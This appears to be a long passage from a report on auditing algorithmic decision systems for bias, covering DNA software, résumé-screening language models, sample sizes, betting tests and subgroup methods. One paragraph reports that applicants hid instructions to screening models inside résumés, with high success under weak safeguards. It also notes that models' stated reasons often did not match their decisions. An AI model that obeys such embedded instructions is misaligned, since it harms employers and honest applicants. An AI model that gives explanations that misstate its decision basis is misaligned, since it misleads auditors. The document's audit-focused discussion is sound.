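These tests look for the source of a gap between groups. A person facing a decision has the narrower concern of whether the software works for cases like theirs. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for testing this in criminal trials. Its main example is software that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample from a crime scene points to the defendant. In a prominent 2016 case, two leading programs led to different conclusions about the same sample.

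Ordinary validation studies report average performance across a broad range of samples. A program could be right for 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong for the other 1%, and that average would not help a defendant whose sample belongs to the 1%. Many of the studies are also not independent. The chief executive of the company that makes TrueAllele, one such program, co-authored seven of the eight TrueAllele validation studies listed in a 2021 review.

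Abebe and colleagues would let the defence choose the test, in three steps:

1. The defence assembles the available test cases, such as DNA mixtures of known composition from earlier studies.
2. It selects sets of cases that resemble the defendant's. One set might match the number of people in the mixture, another the quantity of DNA, and a third both.
3. It chooses a performance measure and a pass mark, such as a maximum rate of wrongly linking innocent people to a sample.

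Let A be the software, F the family of test sets and Q any one set in it. The software passes if

check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F.

The software's worst performance on any set therefore decides the result, regardless of its average. The software also fails if any set contains too few cases to estimate its performance with confidence. In hypothesis-testing terms, the null hypothesis is that the software is inadequate.

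A lender's auditor could adapt the method by choosing likely kinds of applicant before release, such as self-employed people with short credit histories. With 20 relevant features, there are 20 test sets that match on one feature and 190 that match on two. Many of these sets will be small, and testing so many makes false alarms likely.

The method has other limits. A defence lawyer could choose only cases on which the software is known to fail. A judge can exclude irrelevant evidence, but an audit has no judge, so the auditor and auditee would need to agree in advance on rules for choosing cases. The method also assumes that the software's task is well defined and appropriate, so the health-risk algorithm might have passed a check that measured errors in predicted cost. Access can also be an obstacle. TrueAllele's vendor at first offered one defence team its source code only on a read-only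 iPad, with pen and paper for notes. Abebe and colleagues present the framework without testing it, so its cost and detection rate are unknown.

### What staff do with the output

Suppose the lender's model approves 42% of each group, which gives an impact ratio of 1. Loan officers then approve 180 of the 580 rejected applicants in group A and 30 of the 580 in group B. The final approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the ratio falls to 0.75, but the lender would still pass an audit of the model alone.

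Staff can also pass on a model's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Participants chose three candidates to interview from each set of five. Four of the five were similarly qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Some participants were still swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

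The decisions were hypothetical and had a four-minute limit, so the 90% figure may not apply to experienced recruiters. The finding still matters because employers rely heavily on human review. In one survey cited by the lead author in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

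A field experiment in US child protection had a much better result. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 referrals. For a random share of them, social workers could see a risk score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available, but did not follow it mechanically. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, while hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower than in the control group. Workers with the score also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, although Black children made up only about 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but they could not test full automation directly because it was legally and practically infeasible.

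The doctors in the health-risk study corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

The conditions of use probably explain much of the variation. The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, and they discussed each case in a team. An auditor therefore can't assume either that human review will correct a model's errors or that it will fail to. Before release, the lender's own officers could decide a set of past applications, with deliberately wrong recommendations assigned to some of them at random. The auditor would learn how often officers catch the errors, and whether they catch them equally often for both groups.

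### Pipelines that contain a language model

An employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose language model usually has no control over the model's training data or labels. The auditor can still test the choices the employer does make, such as the wording of the prompt, the form of the answer and the order of the candidates.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They asked for judgements in six forms, including pass or fail, a numerical score, and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail decisions did. The order of two résumés significantly affected which one the models chose. The researchers found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste.

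The models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions, so auditors shouldn't treat those reasons as evidence of what caused an outcome. Applicants can also try to manipulate the system by hiding instructions to the model in a résumé. Such instructions worked about 96% of the time with the weakest safeguards and less than 6% once the system clearly separated résumé text from screening rules.

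Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gender gap in salary estimates. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signals of gender and ethnicity. Five models estimated a salary for each version, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The same models' job recommendations differed much less by gender, with management jobs recommended slightly more often for men. An auditor who looked only at the job recommendations could easily have missed the salary gap.

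Descriptive words contributed to the gap along with names and pronouns. The male versions contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". In a smaller experiment that tested the two influences separately, male-coded wording raised salary estimates in all eight cases, while male names, titles and pronouns did so in four. Ordinary descriptive words in free text can therefore act as proxies for gender, and an audit that swaps only names would miss them. The percentages may not apply to current systems, since the models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, both old by late 2026.

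### Which stages have tools

Black and colleagues searched for research that identifies, measures or reduces unfairness at a particular stage of the pipeline. Of about 1,000 fairness papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, about 300 qualified. Most of these concerned statistical modelling, especially ways of adjusting a model to meet a fairness measure. The papers offered many methods for compensating for flawed data but few for preventing flaws during collection. Auditors had several tools for proxy features and almost none for other preparation steps, such as handling missing values.

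The earliest and latest stages had the least support. The reviewers found very little work on whether an organisation should build a model at all, and no techniques for addressing bias that arises when people use a model's output. Experiments by Wilson and colleagues and by Grimon and Mills have since shown how to measure the influence of outputs on staff. Each experiment was purpose-built, though, and an auditor can't yet run an equivalent test with standard software.

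### Would two auditors find the same faults?

Two auditors who run the same test on the same model will usually agree. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared audits of identical models under different numerical settings, such as the hardware's arithmetic precision. In the main analysis, none of the 84 verdicts on language models or the 144 on models of tabular data changed. In a further analysis, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just above 0.05, which reversed the verdict.

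Changes in deployment settings had more effect, altering 6 pass/fail verdicts and 12 rankings, some of which were near ties. Three of the pass/fail changes, all in mortgage data, disappeared when the researchers left out the "Joint" category, used for applications whose two applicants differed in sex or ethnicity. Auditors should therefore agree on how to code groups before they start.

Auditors disagree more when they choose different tests. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to the same ten leading language models. The tests detected bias but differed on which models were more biased, partly because they measured different things. The models leaned towards male stereotypes when they generated text or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, but favoured women when forced to choose between candidates.

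Agreement on causes is probably even lower. Black and colleagues gave 37 students, all with some training in machine learning, a lecture on the pipeline and then half an hour to trace a harm to its source. Many struggled, and one group suggested that a child welfare tool disadvantaged Black families because it recorded only three racial categories, although there was no plausible way for this to produce the disparity. Professional auditors with weeks available should do better, but the Upstart investigators were professionals and searched only one stage.

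No published trial appears to have had independent teams audit the same pipeline. A regulator could run one by planting known faults in a copy of a system, such as a poorly chosen target or a set of deleted records, and counting how many each team finds. Until someone runs such a trial, regulators can trust the individual tests more than an auditor's overall diagnosis. They could already require auditors to report every stage they tested, the alternatives they tried and the results, so that a second auditor can repeat the work and check what the first did not.

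## Querying the model: test cases, sample sizes and stopping rules

Many of the tests described so far involve submitting cases to a model and counting the results. The auditor has to decide which cases to submit, how many, and when they have enough evidence to stop.

### Real records and matched pairs

An auditor can start with the lender's past applications, which contain realistic combinations of income, debt and credit history. Running a random sample of them through the model gives a direct estimate of each group's approval rate. Real records can also reveal disparities in actual use. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers, in which a leading hiring platform recommended Black and Asian applicants less often than others. The researchers estimated that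 equal recommendation rates would have advanced about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates.

Real records don't show whether a model responded to group membership or to something correlated with it, such as income. An auditor can test this with matched pairs by copying an application, changing one trait, and comparing the two decisions. If the decisions differ, the pair is called discordant, and the changed trait is the likely cause.

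Like the paired tests of landlords and employers, matched pairs miss disparities caused by traits that correlate with group membership, such as the disparity from penalizing short credit histories when these are more common in group B. Finding no disparity between matched pairs therefore rules out direct use of group membership but not the use of proxies.

The auditor could change the correlated features too, but then has to decide which ones count as part of the trait. The résumé study by Keita and colleagues varied descriptive words as well as names, titles and pronouns. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gender gap in salary estimates. Changing several features at once can also confound their effects. Each ethnic group's résumés in the study ended with a different clause about affiliations, so its results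 do not separate the effect of ethnicity from the effect of that clause.

A name can signal several things, including education and income. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names per group so that no single name could determine the result. They also tested whether four models could identify the intended group. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions 8%, mostly because they answered that the group could not be determined. If a model doesn't detect a trait in the test cases, finding no effect of that trait is weak evidence that the trait has no effect.

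Two controls are easy to add. The auditor can submit the same application twice, because language models sometimes give different outputs for identical requests. This serves the same purpose as the second white tester in a sandwich test. The auditor can also include a version with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one version of Google's Gemini gave an underqualified résumé a lower score with either a male or a female name than with no name. Comparing only the male and female versions could have missed this.

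### Generated cases

An auditor of a new product may have no suitable records and have to invent test cases. Cen and Alur see this as a strength of black-box queries, since auditors can test extreme situations that haven't happened yet. But invented cases may be unrealistic. If an auditor changes an applicant's age from 60 to 25 but leaves 30 years of credit history in place, the auditor learns nothing about any real applicant from the model's decision.

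Plausible test cases can still mislead if their proportions are wrong. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that an unrepresentative set of queries can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a model approves 90% of strong applicants in both groups, but 30% of borderline applicants in group A and 15% in group B. A test set split equally between strong and borderline cases gives an impact ratio of 0.875, while a set of only borderline cases gives 0.50.

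Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, conclude that results from generated cases apply to the population as the generator represents it. A weakness found this way may affect fewer real people than the test suggests, and finding none does not mean that none exists. Generated cases are therefore better for discovering failures than for estimating how common they are.

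### How many applicants the auditor needs

The previous example of an audit as a hypothesis test used 200 applicants from each group, with approval rates of 60% and 45%. The standard 95% interval for the impact ratio R is

R × e^(±1.96 × s), where s = √[(1 − a) ÷ (n_A × a) + (1 − b) ÷ (n_B × b)].

Here a and b are the approval rates of groups A and B, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants tested. For the lender, s = √(0.40 ÷ 120 + 0.55 ÷ 90), or about 0.097. The margin is then a factor of e^0.19, or 1.21. Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by 1.21 gives the earlier interval of 0.62 to 0.91.

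The interval excludes 1, so the auditor has good evidence that the approval rates differ but cannot yet say whether their ratio is below the 0.80 threshold. With 2,000 applicants per group, the interval narrows to about 0.71 to 0.797, and its upper end is just below the threshold.

| Applicants per group | 95% interval around an observed ratio of 0.75 | Chance that the whole interval falls below 0.80, if the true ratio is 0.75 |
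|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.91 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 to 0.82 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 0.71 to 0.797 | 56% |
| 4,000 | 0.72 to 0.78 | 84% |

The last column matters more for planning, because the observed ratio will rarely equal the true one. An auditor who tests 2,000 applicants per group has little better than even odds of a clear answer, and would need about 3,600 per group for an 80% chance. If the true ratio were 0.70, about 900 per group would be enough, because doubling the distance to the threshold cuts the required sample to roughly a quarter.

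Running a few thousand records through a credit model takes little time, so the usual constraint is the number of records from the smaller group. Suppose the lender has only 500 past applicants from group B. Even with unlimited records from group A, the upper end of the interval would be about 0.83, and the auditor could not show a violation.

### Betting tests

A fixed sample size can waste test cases if a large disparity is obvious early. But an auditor cannot repeat an ordinary significance test every few cases and stop at the first positive result, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In experiments in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023), such repeated testing sometimes produced false alarms more than half the time.

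A betting test lets the auditor look after every case. The auditor acts like a gambler who bets that the system is unfair, and the gambler's winnings measure the evidence. For matched pairs it works as follows:

1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. Draw a matched pair at random and submit both versions. If the decisions are the same, leave the score unchanged.
3. If the model refuses only the group B version, multiply the score by 1.5. If it refuses only the group A version, multiply by 0.5.
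4. Report a disparity if the score reaches 20. Otherwise draw another pair, or stop without a finding.

Eight group B refusals in a row would bring the score to 25.6, enough to report a disparity. Mixed results would take longer to reach that point.

The auditor can stop early and still keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Suppose the model is fair, meaning that in a discordant pair it is equally likely to refuse either version. The average multiplier is then ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so each pair leaves the expected score unchanged. Now suppose the auditor stops when the score reaches 20 or after some maximum number of pairs, whichever comes first. Stopping only means placing no more bets, so the expected final score is still 1. Because the score is never negative, the expected final score must be at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, so that probability is at most 1 in 20.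 This holds for any maximum, so it holds no matter how long the auditor continues. The general result is Ville's inequality.

The test needs few discordant pairs when the disparity is large. If the model refuses the group B version in three quarters of discordant pairs, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.131, per discordant pair. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the score reaches 20 after about 23 discordant pairs on average. The exact figure is slightly higher because the score usually overshoots 20. The auditor may have to submit many more pairs in total, about 460 if only 5% are discordant.

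The best multipliers depend on the size of the disparity. Multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 are ideal if the model refuses the group B version in three quarters of discordant pairs, but if it does so in only 60%, the score tends to shrink and will probably never reach 20. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would detect that smaller disparity after about 150 discordant pairs on average. Chugg and colleagues avoid guessing by adjusting the size of each bet according to earlier results. The guarantee still holds as long as the auditor fixes each bet before seeing the next outcome. To look for a disparity in either direction, the auditor can run one test for each direction and raise both thresholds to 40.

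The method also works without matched pairs. Chugg and colleagues draw one person from each group and bet on the difference between the two outputs. On credit default, census and health insurance data, their test kept the false-alarm rate within the chosen limit. It also nearly always needed fewer cases than repeated ordinary tests with comparable false-alarm rates.

Betting can still require thousands of samples when the true ratio is close to the threshold. The lender's auditor could test the four-fifths rule by counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, then betting that 0.8 times group A's result exceeds group B's on average. If the true ratio is 0.75, even the best fixed bet would take about 2,700 randomly drawn pairs on average, compared with 3,600 applicants per group in the fixed design.

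A regulator could accept betting tests on matched pairs today, since the arithmetic can be done in a spreadsheet and their statistical guarantee does not depend on how the model works. The audit plan would need to specify how the auditor draws pairs and sets bets, because an auditor who had already seen the results could otherwise order the pairs to produce a finding. Auditors can apply the same tests to live decisions after release.

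### Choosing the next query from earlier answers

The tests above use random cases, whereas active methods use cases that the auditor expects to be especially informative. In the method from *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first queries a small set of cases, then trains two stand-in models. Both approximately reproduce the answers so far, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains both models, and repeats until the two gaps are close in size.

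The researchers measured the gap between groups in AUROC, which shows how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. To estimate the gap to within 0.02 for a hate speech detector, their method needed 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. That 41-fold reduction came from a detector they had deliberately made severely biased. When they audited GPT-4.1-mini on inferring people's occupations from biographies, the reduction was about fivefold, from 1,748 queries to 340. With a looser margin of 0.05, the number of queries fell from 212 to 148.

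The method also requires the auditor to have correct labels and group membership for the whole pool of possible queries, about 50,000 in each experiment. The researchers counted queries until the average error fell below the target, but a real auditor could not observe that error. Active selection probably isn't worth the added complexity when a lender lets the auditor run thousands of records freely. It is more useful when a vendor limits or charges for queries.

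*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) extends active auditing to more than two groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the auditor sees only how the model's decisions differ between them. With two groups, the answer is +1 if the model approves only the person from group A, −1 if it approves only the person from group B, and 0 otherwise. For the lender, the average over random pairs would be 0.15, the gap between the 60% and 45% approval rates, however the auditor paired the applicants.

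The auditor keeps a set of candidate rules for predicting these differences and submits only combinations on which the remaining candidates disagree. The rule that remains at the end also suggests where the disparity is concentrated. On COMPAS data, for example, the estimated disparity was larger for non-white people with several previous arrests. In tests on COMPAS, German credit and student data, the method generally had a smaller error after 1,000 queries than direct sampling or trying to reconstruct the whole model, although reconstruction could do better when the true model was among the auditor's candidates.

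Ajarra and Basu also tested a version of their method designed to withstand dishonest model owners. When each answer had a 40% chance of being corrupted, the method's error on COMPAS rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. But the method assumes that the chance of a false answer is below one half for every query. An owner who always lied about the same kind of applicant would violate that assumption, so sealed copies and other safeguards against manipulation are still necessary.

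### What the claim of 20 observations rests on

Zhou and colleagues search for weak spots by combining adaptive selection with betting. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a given share of cases (5% in their experiments) and on which the system scores below a target. After each result, the auditor updates a betting score and chooses which suspected subgroup to sample next. The guarantee against false alarms holds however the auditor searches. They write in the abstract that this can lead to rigorous conclusions "sometimes with as few as 20 observations".

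That figure comes from a favourable case. The study used 448 real science questions but simulated whether a system had answered them correctly. In the most severe condition, the simulated system was 25–40% accurate on chemistry questions and met the 85% target in the other subjects. Tests took only 15–25 observations when the auditor already knew which subgroup was weak, and more when the auditor had to find it.

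A second experiment used real errors that a language model made when extracting information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weakest of 28 categories and needed fewer annotated cases than every fixed-plan auditor except one that was given the weak categories beforehand. Weak categories were not especially hard to find, though, because 11 of the 28 fell below the 83% target.

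A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. In the simulations, auditors with poor search plans often passed systems that had a planted weakness. The procedure had worked as designed, since a pass means only that the auditor's search did not settle on a failing subgroup. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass would show the whole system to be sound only in the limit of a very large search, and only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find any failure eventually. A regulator could act on a failure found this way but should not certify a system because it passed. The auditor also needs a separate random sample to estimate an impact ratio, because cases chosen for their difficulty are not typical.

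### Query audits of hiring models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest recent matched-pair audit of language models in hiring. It used 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each of 14 models output a yes-or-no decision on whether each candidate should get a phone screening. A similar test with 48,048 pairs compared men and women on 13 of the models.

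GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, returned a yes for white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black-named ones. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other 12 models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of a single model.

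Most of these gaps are small under the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo returned "yes" for about 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio for Black-named candidates was about 0.98. The only result below 0.80 was Claude 3 Haiku's ratio for men, which works out at about 0.79. An audit that reported only impact ratios would have missed nearly every effect in the study.

A betting test could also have reduced the number of pairs needed. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of the race pairs, and it rejected the Black-named candidate in 68% of these discordant pairs. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, an auditor drawing one pair per advertisement would have needed about 53 discordant pairs on average, or roughly 900 pairs in total. A test with the same multipliers would probably have missed the smaller disparity in GPT-4o-mini, which rejected the white-named candidate in 58% of its discordant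 pairs.

Names may affect a model's answers even when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 11.7% of the race pairs, but the differences were almost evenly balanced, so its overall gap was only 0.16 points. Some of these differences could be random variation, which auditors could detect by submitting identical requests more than once. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. When the researchers changed the candidates' names, the facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, but the evaluative language shifted slightly, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, these shifts made decisions less stable in both directions instead of consistently harming one group. Auditors should therefore report the share of discordant pairs as well as the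 gap.

The direction of bias can also depend on what the auditor asks for. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' study of screening decisions, but in Keita and colleagues' experiment it estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions. The two studies used different cues, so the type of output requested may not explain the whole difference. Keita and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic hiring details. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

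These audits tested general-purpose models with the researchers' own prompts and mostly fictitious candidates. An employer's product may use a different prompt, add other software or rank candidates against one another. Name swaps also cannot detect the kind of disparity the Stanford researchers found in real applications. Such disparities may arise from qualifications, job histories or other features that differ between groups. A regulator could use published audits to decide which products to examine first. An auditor informing a decision about a particular product needs to query the version the employer will use, with both matched pairs and a representative sample of real applications.

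## Testing subgroups without false alarms or missed groups

Most of the audits described so far compared two broad groups, such as men and women. A model can treat both the same on average and still disadvantage people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from each combination of sex and age below, and approves these shares:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
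|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45% | 75% | 60% |
| Women | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Both sexes | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An auditor can find an impact ratio of 1 both between men and women and between younger and older applicants, even though younger men and older women each have a ratio of only 0.60. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. Researchers call subgroups that combine several traits intersections, after intersectionality, a feminist idea about how disadvantages linked to gender, race, class or disability overlap. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into formal measures for machine learning.

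### Choosing which subgroups to test

The simplest approach is to list the subgroups before seeing any results. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives white women older than 60 as an example. But ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 full combinations, so 10,000 records would leave fewer than ten people in each on average. An auditor therefore has to choose which subgroups to test, for instance by starting with legally protected traits and the harms listed in the impact assessment, and may miss a group nobody thought of.

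An algorithm can search for such groups, but no known method is efficient in general. According to Hsu, Huang and Juba's *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (2024), Kearns and colleagues showed that finding the worst-treated combination is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient general algorithm. Hsu and colleagues found an efficient method for one simple family of subgroups when the features follow a bell curve, which lenders' data rarely do.

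An auditor can split the records in half and search the first half for subgroups with high error rates, using a regression tree, which repeatedly divides people by their features. The auditor then tests only those subgroups on the second half. Testing them on the first half would be misleading, because the search selected them for their high error rates there.

Bias bounties invite outsiders to find subgroups that the developer and the auditor missed. Twitter ran one in 2021 for its image-cropping algorithm, with written submissions and human judges. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, proposed an automated version and tried it in an undergraduate class. Each participant submits a rule defining a subgroup and a replacement model that makes fewer errors on it. The organiser then takes three steps:

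1. Check on held-out data that the subgroup is large enough and that the replacement beats the original by a set margin.
2. Use the replacement for members of that subgroup and the original model for everyone else.
3. Pay the participant in proportion to the improvement.

The replacement model matters because it shows that the subgroup's errors were avoidable, and not just a result of the group being hard to predict. Accepting it also lowers the overall error rate, by half a percentage point if the subgroup makes up 10% of applicants and its own error rate falls by 5 points.

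A bounty can't reveal problems that don't show up in the organiser's data. If a lender's records leave out part of the population, or lack the features that would predict that group's repayment, no submission can fix that. The automated version also needs true outcomes, which a lender doesn't have for applicants it rejected. A bounty before release would probably need confidentiality agreements too, since participants have to see the model's outputs and realistic records.

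### Why many tests produce false alarms

Suppose the auditor tests 50 independent subgroups, all of which the model treats fairly, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. On average, 2.5 of the 50 groups would wrongly appear to be treated unfairly. Real subgroups overlap (women over 60 are also women), which changes the exact figures but doesn't remove the problem. The auditee can also easily dismiss any genuine finding by arguing that somebody who runs 50 tests will always find something.

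One solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The auditor then flags a group only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model is fair, is below 0.001. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, but the auditor needs about 2.2 times as many records to have the same chance of detecting a given disparity.

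The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. To keep this rate at 10% across 50 groups, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank × 0.10 ÷ 50. The auditor flags the group with that p-value and every group ranked before it. This cutoff is 0.002 for the smallest p-value and 0.02 for the tenth smallest.

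### The Cherian–Candès method

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use different standards for flagging a subgroup and for certifying that the model performs adequately on it, because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. Their method needs only held-out records with the model's outputs, the true outcomes and people's traits. For each subgroup G, the disparity is

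ε(G) = (average of L in G) − θ.

Here L is the measure and θ is the target. To examine false positive rates, for example, the auditor takes people who did not reoffend, sets L to 1 for those rated high-risk and 0 for the others, and uses the overall false positive rate as θ.

Flagging works as follows:

1. Choose the subgroups and a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points above the average.
2. Calculate every subgroup's disparity.
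3. Draw a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, so that some records appear twice and others not at all. Recalculate the disparities, and repeat this about 500 times. Statisticians call this the bootstrap.
4. Use the spread of the recalculated values to estimate each disparity's standard error, and from that a p-value for the claim that the true disparity is within the tolerance.
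5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

If a subgroup's false positive rate is 14 points above average with a standard error of 3, it exceeds the 5-point tolerance by three standard errors. Its p-value is about 0.0013, low enough to flag it among 50 groups. A subgroup 8 points above average with the same standard error has a p-value of about 0.16, so the test would normally not flag it.

To certify groups, the auditor uses the same resampled datasets but looks at all the subgroups together:

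1. In each resample, find the subgroup whose disparity fell furthest below its original value, after adjusting for group size, and record the size of that fall.
2. Find the value t that 95% of the recorded falls do not exceed.
3. Use t to calculate a margin for each subgroup, and add the margin to its disparity to get an upper bound.
4. Certify the subgroups whose upper bounds are within the tolerance.

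Since t comes from the worst fall in any subgroup, all the upper bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability in large samples. The method also accounts for overlap between subgroups, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. Cutting a subgroup to a quarter of its size doubles the margin. For very small subgroups, below 1% of the records in the paper's experiments, the margin grows much faster, quadrupling when the subgroup's size is halved.

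*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves its guarantees only for large samples, although it describes the tests as valid in finite ones. In simulations meant to give 90% coverage, all the bounds held at once in only 81–87% of trials with 400 records or fewer, and in 88–91% with 1,600. The method also failed to certify many adequate groups. In one simulation, its better version certified 15% of them with 100 records and 74% with 1,600. In a harder simulation, it never certified more than 6%.

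The flagging method was stricter than necessary when Cherian and Candès tested it on models that predicted Californians' incomes. They used 89 subgroups based on age, race and sex, and the false discovery rate never exceeded 4.5%, although the method allowed 10%.

They also applied it to COMPAS, using records of 6,781 defendants and 48 or 58 subgroups (the paper gives both figures). With a 5-point tolerance, the method traced the higher false positive rate among Black defendants mainly to younger ones. It also flagged nearly every subgroup under 25, so the problem seems to affect young defendants more generally. These subgroup results are more useful to a court than a single comparison by race.

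The same data partly supported Northpointe's defence. Among defendants rated high-risk, Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that Black defendants reoffended at a rate at least 1.87 points higher than white defendants, so a high-risk rating was no less reliable for Black defendants. But the rating was less reliable than average for women, and the method also flagged women under 25 and white women under 25.

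An auditor could use the flagging method today. The software is free, and the COMPAS audit took under half a second on a 2020 laptop. A regulator should be more careful with certificates, which need large samples and assume that the records represent the people who will apply.

### Groups too small to judge

A fixed threshold applies the same cutoff to a group of ten people as to a group of 10,000. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compared a 10-point threshold with statistical tests on COMPAS and census data, repeating each audit on 20 random splits. For one small COMPAS group, the threshold flagged a violation in roughly half the splits, while the test consistently found too little evidence to conclude there was one. In a large census group, the threshold missed a disparity that the test detected.

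Their method uses a standard large-sample test if each group contains at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which combines the counts with a weak starting assumption about the rates. No test can detect disadvantage in a group that is too small. If a system refuses 90% of people overall, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can show that it is disadvantaged. By a rough calculation, all 35 would be refused by chance about 2.5% of the time, which is the usual limit for one direction of a 5% test.

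Kearns and colleagues instead multiplied each disparity by the group's share of the population. A 30-point gap for 1% of applicants then counts the same as a 0.6-point gap for half of them. This avoids false alarms from tiny groups but can miss severe harm to them. When Ferrara and colleagues plotted this measure against their test results, no single cut-off separated the violations from the rest.

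### KAISEN: an audit that tested itself

A wide interval can easily be mistaken for a pass, because the disparity is "not significant". Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) examined this problem in *KAISEN* with models for 16 clinical prediction tasks, such as diabetes, sepsis and hospital readmission. They generated all the patient data, so the results are evidence about how well the audit works, not about real clinical models.

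The audit measured the largest difference between groups in either the true positive rate (the share of actual cases the model catches) or the false positive rate. The detectable gap below is the smallest gap the audit would have about an 80% chance of finding.

| Trait | Average gap | Positive cases in smallest group | Detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 0.70 | 3 | 1.02 | Not tested |
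| Insurance | 0.51 | 39 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The audit could reliably detect only age gaps about three times as large as the one observed, so the lack of a significant result is no evidence that the models treated age groups equally. An audit that reported only significance would still pass them on age. The largest gaps were between groups defined by more than one attribute, which the researchers never tested because they had not set a minimum group size in advance. For race and insurance combined, the smallest reliably detectable gap is above 1, the largest gap possible, so a test could not have reliably detected a gap of any size.

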